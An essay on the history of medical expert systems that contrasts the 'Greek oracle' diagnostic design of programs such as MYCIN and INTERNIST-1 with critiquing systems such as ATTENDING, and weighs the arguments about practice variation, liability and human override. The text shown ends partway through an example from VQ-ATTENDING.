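# The Greek oracle model and critiquing systems in medical decision support

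## Two ways for a program to advise a doctor

Since the 1970s, researchers have written computer programs that advise doctors about individual patients. In most of the early ones, the doctor typed in the patient's symptoms and test results, and the program returned a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Two developers of a leading diagnostic program later called this design the *Greek oracle model*, in which the doctor brings a question, waits, and receives an answer. In a *critiquing system*, the doctor first enters a plan for the patient, and the program comments on its risks, its omissions, and possible alternatives. Perry Miller, an anesthesiologist at Yale, published a program of this kind in 1983, and some researchers have since argued that critiquing is the better way to advise a doctor.

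Both designs are *expert systems*, programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge gathered from experts or the literature. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divide such a program into two main parts. The *knowledge base* stores the facts and rules of the field, and the *inference engine* applies them to a case. Because the two are separate, an expert can correct a medical rule without rewriting the inference engine. A *consultation* is one session in which a doctor enters a case and receives advice.

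In the 1970s, Buchanan, Shortliffe and their colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that asked the doctor about a patient with an infection and then recommended antibiotics. One of its rules was roughly that if an organism is gram-positive and round and grows in clumps, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that it is *Staphylococcus* (reprinted in Glenn Rennels and Perry Miller, *Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care*, 1988).

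### A consultation with INTERNIST-1

INTERNIST-1 had a much wider field than MYCIN. A group at the University of Pittsburgh built it to make diagnoses across the whole of internal medicine. Randolph Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, describes the three founding members. Jack Myers was a former chairman of medicine to whom other clinicians took their most puzzling cases. Harry Pople was a computer scientist. Randolph Miller himself joined in 1973 as a second-year medical student. (He is no relation in this story to Perry Miller of Yale. Randolph Miller worked on INTERNIST-1 and later declared the oracle model dead, while Perry Miller built the critiquing program ATTENDING.)

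The knowledge base consisted mainly of disease profiles, which are lists of the findings that can occur in each disease. A finding might be a symptom, a physical sign, a laboratory result or a fact such as the patient's age. By 1982 the group had put about 15 person-years into it, and it covered over 500 diseases and some 3,550 findings. Three numbers governed how a finding counted:

- **Evoking strength** (0 to 5) expresses how strongly a finding points to a particular disease. At 0 the finding is too common to be of any help. At 5 it occurs in that disease alone.
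- **Frequency** (1 to 5) expresses how often patients with the disease have the finding. A 1 means rarely, a 3 about half the time, and a 5 practically always.
- **Import** (1 to 5) belongs to the finding itself, whatever the disease. At 1 a doctor can easily ignore it. At 5 some final diagnosis has to account for it.

Randolph Miller compares evoking strength to positive predictive value and frequency to sensitivity. The frequencies came from the medical literature, and the evoking strengths came mostly from the judgment of Myers and other senior clinicians.

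The program turned these small numbers into points on a steeper scale, which Randolph Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) published in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*:

| Value | Finding present, disease explains it (by evoking strength) | Finding expected but absent (by frequency) | Finding present, disease does not explain it (by import) |
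|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The same paper prints the full profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation that heavy drinking causes, so a reader can score an invented patient by hand. Suppose the patient has a history of chronic alcoholism (evoking strength 2, 10 points), tenderness over the liver (2, 10 points), jaundice (1, 4 points) and fever (0, 1 point). These findings add up to 25 points. The patient's appetite is normal, which subtracts 15 points because loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in this disease. The patient also has arthritis, which is not in the profile. The paper gives no import for arthritis, but an import of 3 would subtract another 10 points, leaving alcoholic hepatitis with a score of zero.

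A liver biopsy then shows Mallory bodies, which are clumps of protein inside the liver cells. They have an evoking strength of 3 and add 20 points. But the biopsy does not show the white blood cells that almost every case has around the liver's small vessels. That finding has a frequency of 5, so its absence subtracts 30 points. The score falls to −10, although one of the two biopsy results supports the diagnosis.

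Only the differences between the scores of competing diseases affected INTERNIST-1's diagnosis. The group's paper reproduces a consultation from 1981 about a woman over 55 with jaundice and a swollen abdomen, a case that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. The user first entered about fifty findings as present and fifteen as absent, all in the program's own vocabulary. INTERNIST-1 then scored every disease that could explain any of the findings present and temporarily dropped those that scored too far below the highest-scoring one.

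The program then determined which of the remaining diseases were rivals and which might coexist in the same patient. It counted two diseases as rivals if the pair explained nothing more than one of them did alone. In this case the leading diagnosis was chronic active hepatitis, and its one rival was primary biliary cirrhosis, another liver disease.

If the leader had been 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program would have announced it at once. (The group chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease.) With a lead of 46 to 89 points, the program asked about findings specific to the leader. When five or more diseases were within 45 points of the top, it asked about findings that nearly all patients with those diseases have, because a few negative answers could rule some of them out. With two to four diseases that close together,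 it asked the questions most likely to distinguish them. It asked all the useful questions about history and physical examination before going on to expensive or invasive tests.

INTERNIST-1 asked about cholesterol, fatty deposits in the skin, abnormal red blood cells and kidney function. The user answered "no" or "not available" each time, and the program concluded chronic active hepatitis. It then set aside the findings this diagnosis explained and started over with the rest. Diseases with a known link to the first diagnosis got a bonus of 20 points times the frequency of the link, which helped the program reach two complications, fluid in the abdomen and hepatic encephalopathy (a brain disturbance caused by liver failure). The users stopped the program at that point.

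The doctor worked quite hard in a consultation like this, which typically took 60 to 90 minutes, but all of the work was clerical. The doctor could not enter an opinion about what was wrong with the patient, and the program could not explain how it had reached its own. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Eta Berner and Tonya La Lande (2007) likewise observe that early expert systems in general were meant to come up with "the answer", and that the user was a passive recipient of it.

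### How accurate was it?

Randolph Miller, Pople and Myers tested INTERNIST-1 on the *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*, a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each exercise, an expert discussant reasons through the record of a real and usually difficult case before the pathologist reveals the answer. The group gave the program only the information the discussant had, and left its knowledge base unchanged throughout the test. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses, and the group compared the program's performance with that of the treating doctors and the discussants.

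| Of 43 major diagnoses | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative (ranked first) | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program got 58 percent of the diagnoses right, the hospital doctors 65 percent and the discussants 81 percent. In 11 of the program's 18 misses, the hospital doctors, the discussant or both had also missed the diagnosis.

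The comparison favors the program somewhat. Project members started with 42 cases from 1969 and dropped 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one of the major diagnoses. This was reasonable for a test of the reasoning procedure, but a doctor in a clinic cannot exclude such patients, and the project members estimated that the knowledge base covered only 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. They had also read the final diagnoses before anyone typed in the cases, and translating a case record into a fixed vocabulary of 3,550 terms leaves some room for judgment.

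INTERNIST-1's own developers did not think it was reliable enough for use with patients. Its most common error, which it made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, it treated low blood potassium as a result of hepatic encephalopathy rather than a possible trigger for it.

Still, this was a respectable result for 1982, on cases that editors had picked for their difficulty, so the critics of the oracle model were attacking a program that performed reasonably well. But the test only compared the program with doctors. Nobody measured whether a doctor would do better with the program than without it, a question that matters a good deal for the later dispute.

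### Starting from the doctor's plan

An anesthetist using Perry Miller's ATTENDING described the patient, the operation and the intended anesthetic by choosing from menus. In an example from Rennels and Perry Miller, the patient had severe asthma and might also have lost a lot of fluid, and his anesthetist proposed to induce anesthesia with thiopental. The program responded with a paragraph of English prose, which pointed out that thiopental might tighten an asthmatic's airways and might lower the blood pressure of someone short of fluid. It also discussed ketamine as an alternative that avoids both problems, then left the choice to the anesthetist.

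A program that follows the Greek oracle model takes in findings and returns a conclusion, whereas a critiquing system also takes in the doctor's own diagnosis or plan and returns comments on it.

INTERNIST-1 and ATTENDING also differed in the kind of decision they dealt with, which is easy to confuse with the difference in how they gave advice. INTERNIST-1 dealt with *diagnosis*, or what is wrong with the patient, while ATTENDING dealt with *management*, or what to do about it. A diagnosis often has a correct answer that a pathologist can confirm, which is why Randolph Miller and his colleagues could count hits and misses. Management may have several good answers. Competent doctors treat the same kind of patient differently (this is called *practice variation*), and Rennels and Perry Miller expected critiquing to be most useful in fields such as anesthesia that leave much room for such variation.

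Knowledge about management also goes out of date faster. Randolph Miller estimates that knowledge about the best treatment has a half-life of a few years, while knowledge about the findings an untreated disease produces has a half-life of decades to centuries. Work on MYCIN stopped in 1978, and its builders wrote in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that within five years a new generation of antibiotics had left its knowledge base badly outdated. A critiquing system for antibiotics would have had the same problem.

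Both the oracle and critiquing designs can be used for either diagnosis or management. MYCIN was an oracle that gave advice on management. QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, applied critiquing to diagnosis with a function that let a doctor enter a suspected diagnosis and see which findings it explained and which expected ones were missing. Both designs have also been used for ventilator settings. Ventilator Manager, from 1978 to 1980, read the monitors of patients on breathing machines and printed suggested changes, without weighing one option against another. Perry Miller's VQ-ATTENDING asked for the doctor's proposed settings and discussed them. An argument that critiquing is better may therefore apply only to anesthesia, not to critiquing in general.

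It is also unclear how much less a critiquing system needs to know. William Schwartz, Ramesh Patil and Peter Szolovits wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987) that a program can judge whether a doctor's plan is reasonable far more easily than it can create one. They offered no measurements, and MYCIN's early history suggests otherwise. Buchanan and Shortliffe recall that their group first wanted a program to monitor doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and warn about inappropriate ones. They soon realized that this program would need expertise in choosing antibiotics. Because they would have to build in that expertise anyway, and because connecting the three hospital computers that held the data was difficult, they made a program that doctors could consult instead. Perhaps spotting a bad plan is easy in some fields and nearly as hard as making a good one in others.

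The main publications in the dispute appeared between 1982 and 1990. The test of INTERNIST-1 was published in August 1982. In April 1983 Perry Miller presented ATTENDING to anesthesiologists in *Critiquing Anesthetic Management*, and in the same year, in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, he contrasted it with programs that in effect try to tell a doctor how to practice. His book *Expert Critiquing Systems* followed in 1986. In 1990 Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who had themselves worked on oracle-style programs, criticized the model in a two-page paper, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*.

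## The arguments against programs that issue diagnoses

When Perry Miller and others argued against the Greek oracle model in the 1980s, such programs had seen very little routine use. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that in 1987 few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. So the critics reasoned from what they knew about medical practice, the law and their own colleagues. Some of their premises were predictions about how doctors would behave, while others were claims about what diagnosis is that no trial could settle.

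### Perry Miller's case

Perry Miller (1983), in *ATTENDING*, complained that other medical programs "in effect attempt to tell a physician what to do". Doctors were free to ignore MYCIN, but Miller objected to the position of a doctor presented with a finished treatment. He thought that a program that criticized the doctor's own plan might avoid certain social, medical and medicolegal drawbacks of the usual design. Johan van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, cites Miller's 1986 book and is similarly cautious, describing critiquing as an approach that some researchers prefer for some medical fields.

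The most developed argument concerns the medical drawback and starts from practice variation. In *Critiquing* (1994), a dissertation proposal at the University of Pennsylvania, Abigail Gertner writes that doctors differ in training, expertise and available resources, and that some decisions depend on subjective judgments that an expert system cannot easily model. A program that prints a single plan therefore has to pick one of several acceptable ones. A doctor who had a different plan in mind cannot tell from the program's choice whether they have made a mistake or simply prefer another option.

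Suppose that 100 doctors each treat a similar patient. Fourteen choose a plan that experts would reject (about the rate that Gertner reports for trauma care), and the other 86 divide evenly among three acceptable plans. A program that recommends only one of the three would disagree with all 14 bad plans and about 57 acceptable ones. About four out of five of its disagreements would be false alarms, and doctors who learn to ignore those will probably ignore the rest too. A critiquing system that accepts all three plans would comment only on the 14 bad ones.

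But an oracle could print all three plans, which would remove the false alarms without requiring the doctor to enter anything extra. The remaining argument is about attention. Gertner thinks that a doctor in an emergency would have to work much harder to interpret a program's plan in terms of their own reasoning than to read a short comment on what they already intend to do.

Variation can also hide error. Gertner's figure comes from a test of TraumAID, a Pennsylvania program that recommends care for patients with penetrating injuries, such as gunshot wounds, to the chest and abdomen. Expert judges compared its plans with the care doctors had given in 97 cases. They rated the doctors' care unacceptable in 14 cases and the program's plans unacceptable in 4. The doctors' most common errors included ordering risky tests without justification, leaving out appropriate treatment, and being slow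 to do something urgent. The comparison slightly favors the program, because a plan on paper never has to wait for an operating room, and Gertner notes that the errors did not always affect the patient's outcome. Still, the doctors' choices in those 14 cases were not legitimate preferences, and a blunt recommendation might have been better for their patients than a tactful comment.

The social drawback is that doctors may refuse to use an oracle at all. According to Gertner, physicians have tended to reject technology that they see as intrusive, time-consuming or a challenge to their judgment. A critiquing system has only a secondary role in the decision and need not comment unless it detects a significant problem. On this argument, making a system acceptable to doctors is worth some sacrifice in other respects, because a system they don't use can't help patients.

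The claim that doctors would resent an oracle more than a critiquing system is a prediction that surveys can check, and it may be wrong. A doctor who disagrees with an oracle can ignore it, whereas a critiquing system comments when it finds fault with the doctor's own plan. A critiquing system also requires more typing, since the doctor must enter a plan as well as the patient's data, unless the program can read both from the medical record.

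Gertner adds her own argument, that an oracle's advice serves doctors poorly whether they treat it as orders or as a loose guide. TraumAID, for example, prints an updated plan whenever it receives new information. Doctors who treat this plan as orders have to set aside their own skill, which is unreasonable to ask. This is also inefficient, because a doctor who is managing the patient well doesn't need to look at the plan. If doctors treat it as a loose guide, the program has nothing to contribute once they depart from it, which is when they are most likely to need help.

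She illustrates the alternative with an imagined resident treating a patient with a gunshot wound in the abdomen who is in shock and losing blood. The resident plans a CT scan to find the bleeding, then surgery. A senior surgeon interrupts to point out that an abdominal X-ray would give the same information faster, and that a chest X-ray would show whether the bullet had traveled upward. The surgeon's advice is useful because it starts from what the resident is about to do and explains what is wrong with it.

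I think that Gertner's dilemma is partly a complaint about one program's output.

 

TraumAID takes account of the procedures the doctor has already carried out, so when the doctor departs from its advice, it plans again from the new situation. It does not explain why the departure was a mistake. An oracle could supply much of that explanation by comparing its new plan with its old one.

### Who answers for the decision

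Perry Miller's medicolegal drawback is most naturally read as a point about responsibility. If a program supplies the treatment, the doctor must answer for a decision they did not work out themselves. With a critiquing system, the doctor still makes the plan. Miller claimed only that critiquing may avoid drawbacks of this kind, not that it would protect a doctor in court. A written critique could even weaken the defense of a doctor who ignored it, because a patient's lawyer could produce the warning afterwards.

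Two years later, Randolph Miller, Schaffner and Meisel asked in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* (1985) when a medical program is appropriate, who should use it, and what legal status it has when it gives medical advice. They also asked how anyone could determine that a program was safe, and whether programs could communicate well enough to prevent harmful misunderstandings. They wrote that few if any definitive answers were available.

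If the law treats a program's advice as a service, like a colleague's opinion, an injured patient would normally have to show negligence, meaning that somebody failed to take reasonable care. If it treats the program as a product, strict liability may apply, and a harmful defect can be enough even if the maker was careful. In *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, Kenneth Goodman, Reid Cushman and Randolph Miller (2014) see additional legal concerns when a company sells patients a program that gives advice about their individual cases.

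Goodman and his co-authors also return to the 1985 question of who should use such programs, and they think nobody can answer it until someone specifies exactly which clinical questions the program will address. The candidates included doctors, nurses, physicians' assistants, students, patients, and evaluators working for insurers or the government. Students are a fairly easy case, provided that the program's educational content is sound. Patients and insurance gatekeepers are harder cases, because a user of a diagnostic program has to be able to recognize its mistakes, which takes knowledge of both medicine and the software.

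Another argument against the oracle design, which the 2014 chapter does not make, is that an oracle gives the same confident answer to anyone who can type in the findings, whether a specialist or a frightened patient. A critiquing system needs a user who already has a plan, which screens out many people who could not judge its reply. But this also means the system has little to offer them, and people without a doctor at hand may need advice most.

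### Judgment and computation

In *Clinical Judgment and Computers* (1980), Marsden Blois was less interested in where doctors could use computers than in the question "Where must we use human beings?" In his account, medical care involves many kinds of inference, all of which people can perform by judgment and some of which machines can perform by computation. He thought the evidence made it feasible to separate the inferences that machines can perform from those that require human judgment.

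Blois argued that the start of a case needs human judgment and that machines are suited to the narrower problems that come later. At the start, almost anything might be relevant. When a patient says that she is tired, the doctor has to decide whether to ask about her sleep, her marriage, her periods or her job. As the doctor narrows the possibilities, the relevant facts become fewer and better defined, until the remaining problem may be as precise as working out a dose from the patient's weight and kidney function.

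INTERNIST-1 fits this description well, since its user did the open-ended part of the case before the program began scoring diagnoses. On Blois's view, such an oracle covers only the last stretch of the path from patient to diagnosis, though it appears to cover all of it. Critiquing seems a better fit, since the doctor handles the open-ended start and the program checks a specific proposal.

The weak point is that the boundary between judgment and computation may only reflect what experts can put into words. In a chapter of van der Lei's thesis, Mark Musen and van der Lei say it is hard to build a knowledge base by interviewing experts because experts have little insight into how they solve problems. When researchers asked stockbrokers how much weight they gave to features of an investment, the answers correlated poorly with the weights that a statistical analysis of their decisions revealed.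 In another study, plant pathologists stated their rules for classifying soybean diseases, and a computer derived different, more accurate rules from cases the pathologists had previously diagnosed.

A program that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the rules behind a judgment, so a doctor's inability to state them is poor evidence that a machine cannot make the judgment. Blois's boundary described the programs of 1980 reasonably well, but it was always likely to change.

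### The exchange of 1990

James Mazoué drew a much more radical conclusion in *Diagnosis Without Doctors* (1990). He was arguing against what both sides called the *standard view*, on which diagnostic programs may be useful aids to doctors but cannot replace them. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Human diagnosis is prone to many kinds of error.
2. Collecting the data about a patient is a separate task from working out the diagnosis, so people can do the first and a program the second.
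3. If programs became more accurate at the second task, keeping doctors in their traditional role would expose patients to errors that someone could have avoided.
4. It would then be unethical to keep doctors in that role.

Mazoué thought that progress had been encouraging enough to consider "human-assisted computer diagnosis", which reverses the usual order of who assists whom.

Randolph Miller replied that the standard view should remain standard. He particularly disputed the second step, arguing that diagnosis is more than attaching a disease label to a set of findings, and that doing it efficiently and ethically takes a broad knowledge of people as well as diseases. He had spent well over a decade building one of the diagnostic programs of the time, and he denied that they were reliable enough to replace anyone.

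Goodman and colleagues describe the standard view in more detail. They argue that doctors should treat even excellent programs as subordinate to their own judgment, because the treating doctor understands the patient's situation and can make compassionate decisions. The state licenses clinicians but not algorithms, so doctors have a duty to learn a program's limits and not to give up their own judgment automatically. They also argue that hospitals should not use diagnostic programs where a knowledgeable clinician cannot immediately override faulty advice. In the chapter's summary, they write that they would not allow software to overrule a human decision.

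A program might correctly diagnose a patient with HIV, for example, but someone still has to explain what this means, in terms the patient can follow and in a way that makes later treatment more likely to succeed. Many jurisdictions have required counseling before and after an HIV test.

INTERNIST-1 provides some evidence against Mazoué's second step. The program chose its next questions according to which diseases it ranked highest, so it intertwined collecting data with reasoning about them. Yet this shows only that whoever does one task should probably do the other as well, not that a person must do both. Similarly, the HIV example shows that patients need a person (or at least a good communicator) after the diagnosis, but a program could still have made the diagnosis.

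### Which premises still hold

Language models now match or beat doctors on many written cases, which removes one premise of Randolph Miller's reply, that programs are too unreliable for the question to arise. The rest of his reply is less affected. By the time a case is written up, somebody has already talked to the patient, examined them and decided what to record, so a model given that case starts some way past Blois's open start. Models can also converse with patients in ordinary language, without the fixed vocabulary that confined INTERNIST-1, but a good score on written cases is not by itself evidence that they do well at that earlier stage.

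The licensing premise accurately describes the present rules, but legislatures can change who may practice medicine, so those rules cannot show that doctors ought to keep the role. The premises about practice variation, explanation and responsibility still hold because they do not depend on the program's accuracy.

The hardest premise to assess is that a doctor who can override the program makes its advice safer. Suppose that a program gives the right answer in a share *p* of cases. The doctor replaces a share *c* of its wrong answers with right ones, and spoils a share *s* of its right answers by overriding them. Together they are right in

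*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

of the cases. This is better than the program alone only if *c*/*s* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose a doctor corrects half of a program's errors and changes one in ten of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the program is right 58 percent of the time, as INTERNIST-1 was on its hospital cases, the doctor raises the accuracy to about 73 percent. If the program is right 90 percent of the time, the same doctor lowers it to 86 percent. To improve on the more accurate program, the doctor would have to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one.

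This arithmetic supports Mazoué's argument only when the program is more accurate on the patients in question, including in the work that comes before the written case, and the decision has a right answer. In management, several plans may be acceptable, so "spoiling" a correct answer often means choosing another correct one.

The standard view also has a gap in how it measures progress. Goodman and colleagues propose to test whether clinicians perform better with a program than they do without it. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to give doctors the program, but it doesn't measure how the program performs alone, which Mazoué would also want to know. Goodman and his co-authors do acknowledge that people might not always outperform programs, and they say researchers must keep testing whether people do.

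### Is a critic just an oracle that speaks second?

One objection to critiquing systems is that their design hardly differs from that of programs that issue diagnoses. A program needs some standard of what is right to find fault with a doctor's plan. If the standard is detailed enough to suggest what the doctor should do instead, it amounts to a recommended plan. The program then has an answer before the doctor types anything, but shows it only after the doctor has finished.

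Some critiquing systems work like this. Gertner describes her system as evaluating the doctor's behavior against the plan the system rates as optimal, and responding only to significant problems. She built the critiquing module on top of TraumAID, which already produced complete plans. In 1983, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe had similarly adapted an existing consultation system to critique its users' plans.

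One reply is that a program can sometimes identify a bad plan without identifying the best one. ATTENDING could warn against thiopental for an asthmatic without ranking every other anesthetic. A knowledge base of such warnings would rule out unacceptable plans and leave the doctor to choose among the rest. This works well for known dangers but less well for omissions, because a program can detect a missing test only if it has some information about which tests the patient needs.

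There is little evidence that a critique can be right when there is no settled best answer. The closest is an evaluation of DiscovErr, a program that checks whether doctors' treatment of type 2 diabetes follows clinical guidelines. Two diabetes experts judged 172 of its comments, and *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* reports that they fully or partly agreed about 171 of them. Both experts considered 89 percent of the comments important. But the evaluation did not measure whether the experts agreed about the best treatment, so it does not show that specialists who disagree about treatment can still agree about criticism. These two may simply have had similar views. They were also judging comments they had been given, which probably produces more agreement than asking each of them to write a critique from scratch.

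The other reply is to accept the objection but argue that it matters that the program gives its view second. If the doctor commits to a plan before seeing the program's view, there are two separate opinions about the patient, and a disagreement between them is informative. With an oracle, the doctor may never form an opinion of their own, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the program changed the doctor's mind. A critiquing program can also skip everything it and the doctor agree on. Gertner wants her program to leave out what the doctor already knows, what any user would know, and trivial differences between the program's preferences and the doctor's.

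A critiquing program has to do an oracle's job and also the rather difficult job of working out the doctor's intentions, which an oracle never has to consider. Van der Lei points out that a doctor who criticizes a colleague's treatment has to reconstruct what the colleague was trying to achieve. A drug may look like a poor choice until one learns which side effect the colleague wanted to avoid.

### A wrong first idea

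The other objection is that a critiquing program comments on the doctor's plan, so if the doctor has misunderstood the case from the start, the program may improve the details of a plan that should be dropped. For example, a doctor might treat a patient for essential hypertension, which is high blood pressure without an identifiable cause, when the real cause is a narrowed kidney artery. A program that works from the doctor's diagnosis could offer sensible comments on the choice of drug and the dose, but the patient would still be treated for the wrong condition.

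There are reasons to expect doctors to make this kind of mistake. Gertner suggests that the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, could lead physicians to omit relevant tests and jump to a diagnosis on easily available but insufficient evidence. Psychologists have found such biases in experts, including surgeons, as well as in untrained people. Having to type in a plan before receiving any advice might even strengthen the doctor's attachment to it, although this is a guess that would need an experiment.

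A critic's silence makes the problem worse. Expert systems are often *brittle*, meaning that they fail on kinds of cases their developers did not consider. An oracle that fails in this way prints a wrong answer, and a doctor has at least a chance of noticing that it is absurd. A critic that comments only on significant problems may print nothing, which the doctor can easily take for approval. A critic with gaps as large as INTERNIST-1's would have no useful comments on a quarter or more of the major diagnoses in its field, and its users could not tell whether it was silent because it had found no significant problem or because it lacked the relevant knowledge.

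If an oracle program gives a wrong diagnosis before the doctor has formed one, the doctor may adopt it (automation bias). A critiquing system responds to the doctor's own judgment, so it may leave the doctor's mistakes uncorrected. The choice between them depends partly on whether the doctor's or the program's first ideas are more often wrong, and the answer may well have changed since the 1980s.

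A critiquing program can question the diagnosis behind a doctor's order as well as the order itself. Gertner proposes that when a doctor orders something for no apparent reason, the program should check whether it is meant to treat a diagnosis that the evidence only partly supports. But to do this reliably, the program has to diagnose the patient itself, and the more completely it does so, the more it resembles an oracle that gives its diagnosis after the doctor has made one. A program that only issues warnings avoids this resemblance, but it is the kind of critiquing program most likely to leave a doctor's mistaken first diagnosis uncorrected.

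## How ATTENDING criticized an anesthetic plan

Before an operation, an anesthetist described the patient and the surgery to ATTENDING and entered a plan with four parts. *Premedication* covers any drugs given beforehand, for example to relieve anxiety. *Induction* puts the patient to sleep, *intubation* places a breathing tube in the windpipe, and *maintenance* keeps the patient asleep until the surgeon has finished.

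Perry Miller identified three problems that a program must solve before it can discuss an anesthetic plan. It must explore every reasonable approach to the patient, including those the doctor did not choose. It must also compare the risks and benefits of these approaches and turn the comparison, which may be complicated, into readable prose.

### A plan as a path through networks

Perry Miller stored the possible anesthetic plans in *augmented transition networks*, a formalism that the computer scientist William Woods had published in 1970 for analyzing English sentences. A network consists of *states* and *arcs* that lead from one state to another. In a grammar, an arc might stand for a noun or a verb, and a path from the first state to the last stands for a sentence. In ATTENDING, an arc stood for an action, such as giving halothane gas, and a complete path stood for an anesthetic plan.

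An arc could also stand for another network. The network for general anesthesia, for example, had an arc for intubation. That arc led to a separate network with choices such as intubating the patient awake or using a *rapid sequence*, in which the anesthetist gives the induction drug and a fast muscle relaxant in quick succession. The rapid-sequence arc led to a further network with a choice of muscle relaxants. When the program finished a network, it returned to the one it had come from. High-level networks held the broad choices, such as general or regional anesthesia, and lower-level ones held the details.

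Rennels and Perry Miller reproduce a diagram of one such path. The plan is general anesthesia, with thiopental for induction, succinylcholine for rapid-sequence intubation, and nitrous oxide, curare and enflurane for maintenance. The order of the arcs is largely arbitrary, so the path shows what the anesthetist chose but not exactly when each action happens.

Networks can represent many plans with few arcs. Suppose an anesthetist can give or omit premedication, and can choose among four ways to intubate, three ways to induce anesthesia and two gases for maintenance. These choices allow 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 plans, but the networks need only 11 arcs to represent them. If each choice can be judged separately, the program also needs only 11 assessments of risk instead of 48. Whether choices could be judged separately turned out to affect where critiquing would work.

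### Comparing the risks

Each arc had a list of the risks its technique might pose in different patients. According to Gertner, the arcs were linked to "Problem Management Frames", which held the implications of particular medical problems for the anesthetic. When the anesthetist entered asthma, for example, the program could find the techniques that asthma makes more dangerous.

The anesthetist had proposed thiopental for the man with asthma, who might also be short of fluid. The induction network also included ketamine and inhaled gases.

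Rennels and Perry Miller do not print the program's intermediate results, but counting risks gives a rough idea of the comparison. Thiopental has two relevant risks, tightened airways and low blood pressure. Halothane would remove only the first, because it relaxes the airways but lowers blood pressure, while ketamine would remove both. The printed paragraph discusses ketamine and does not mention a gas.

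Simply counting risks gives a trivial risk the same weight as a deadly one. It may also fail to separate the options. If the man had asthma but plenty of fluid, halothane and ketamine would come out about equal. ATTENDING's first assessment of risk was rough too, but the program could then refine it with what Perry Miller called *contextual preference rules*. For instance, a rule might make ketamine a less preferred choice in a patient with coronary disease, because the drug raises heart rate and blood pressure. The whole method was heuristic, meaning it relied on rules of thumb.

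### Writing the critique

After the comparison, the program passed the doctor's plan and any alternatives worth discussing to a prose generator. Perry Miller's method for generating the prose, PROSENET, separated the organization of the content from its expression in English. The generator also used transition networks, a formalism Woods had originally applied to language.

The program assembled its text from stored words and sentence fragments that suited the patient and the plan. The opening of the asthma paragraph shows where fragments were joined: "In regard to induction, induction using thiopental could have two possible risks". The paragraph then connects each risk to one of the man's problems and gives a reason for each advantage of ketamine.

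Gertner adds that the critiques confirmed decisions the program found acceptable. This partly answers the worry that a doctor will mistake a critic's silence for approval, because a doctor who reads a confirmation knows that the program checked the decision. But the program can still confirm a bad decision if its knowledge base lacks the relevant risk.

Rennels and Perry Miller regard critiquing as a form of explanation. MYCIN could explain a conclusion by translating the rules behind it into English, but its developers found that this did not produce adequate explanations. They followed the program's chain of rules, which was not necessarily how a doctor would think about the patient. ATTENDING's explanations followed the order of the doctor's own plan.

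The anesthetist kept the final choice, but the asthma paragraph strongly favors ketamine. It lists two risks of thiopental, two advantages of ketamine, and no drawbacks of ketamine, although the drug can cause hallucinations and frightening dreams as patients wake up. An experienced anesthetist would know this and could weigh it, but a beginner might reasonably read the paragraph as a recommendation to use ketamine.

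Beginners were among the first users. In 1983, Perry Miller reported that ATTENDING was in experimental use for teaching anesthesia residents, who are doctors training in the specialty. Teaching suits a critiquing system because residents have to practice making plans anyway, so typing one in is part of the exercise. A poor critique of an invented case harms nobody, and a senior doctor can correct the program's mistakes.

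Michael Harrison and F. Johnson's earlier program for anesthetists, published in 1980, had about a thousand rules, most of which linked one detail about the patient to one recommendation, such as to avoid a type of drug or to use a certain technique. It did not ask for the anesthetist's plan. Because the rules worked separately, the recommendations could contradict one another, and the program largely lacked rules to resolve such conflicts, so the user had to sort them out. ATTENDING's networks let it compare complete alternatives for the same step, so it could point out that ketamine deals with both of the asthmatic patient's problems.

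### Ventilators and treatment goals

Perry Miller built several more critiquing programs over the next few years. VQ-ATTENDING, which he described in a 1985 paper, dealt with patients on mechanical ventilators. The doctor entered basic facts about the patient, the latest blood gas measurements, and the current and proposed ventilator settings.

In the published example, the patient has increased pressure inside the skull. The oxygen pressure in the arteries is 40 mm Hg, about half of what it should be. The carbon dioxide pressure is normal at 44 mm Hg, and the blood is too alkaline, with a pH of 7.60. The ventilator delivers eight breaths a minute, each 800 cubic centimeters and 60 percent oxygen. It also keeps a pressure of 10 cm of water in the lungs at the end of each breath (positive end-expiratory pressure, or *PEEP*), which helps hold the air sacs open. The doctor proposes to raise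 the rate to 11 breaths a minute and PEEP to 12 cm, and to leave the other settings alone.

The program first used if-then rules to infer this patient's treatment goals. For oxygenation, the main goal was to get enough oxygen into the blood. The secondary goals were to avoid oxygen toxicity (damage from breathing too much oxygen for too long) and the risks of high PEEP. According to the critique, the main goal might override the other two because the patient was so short of oxygen.

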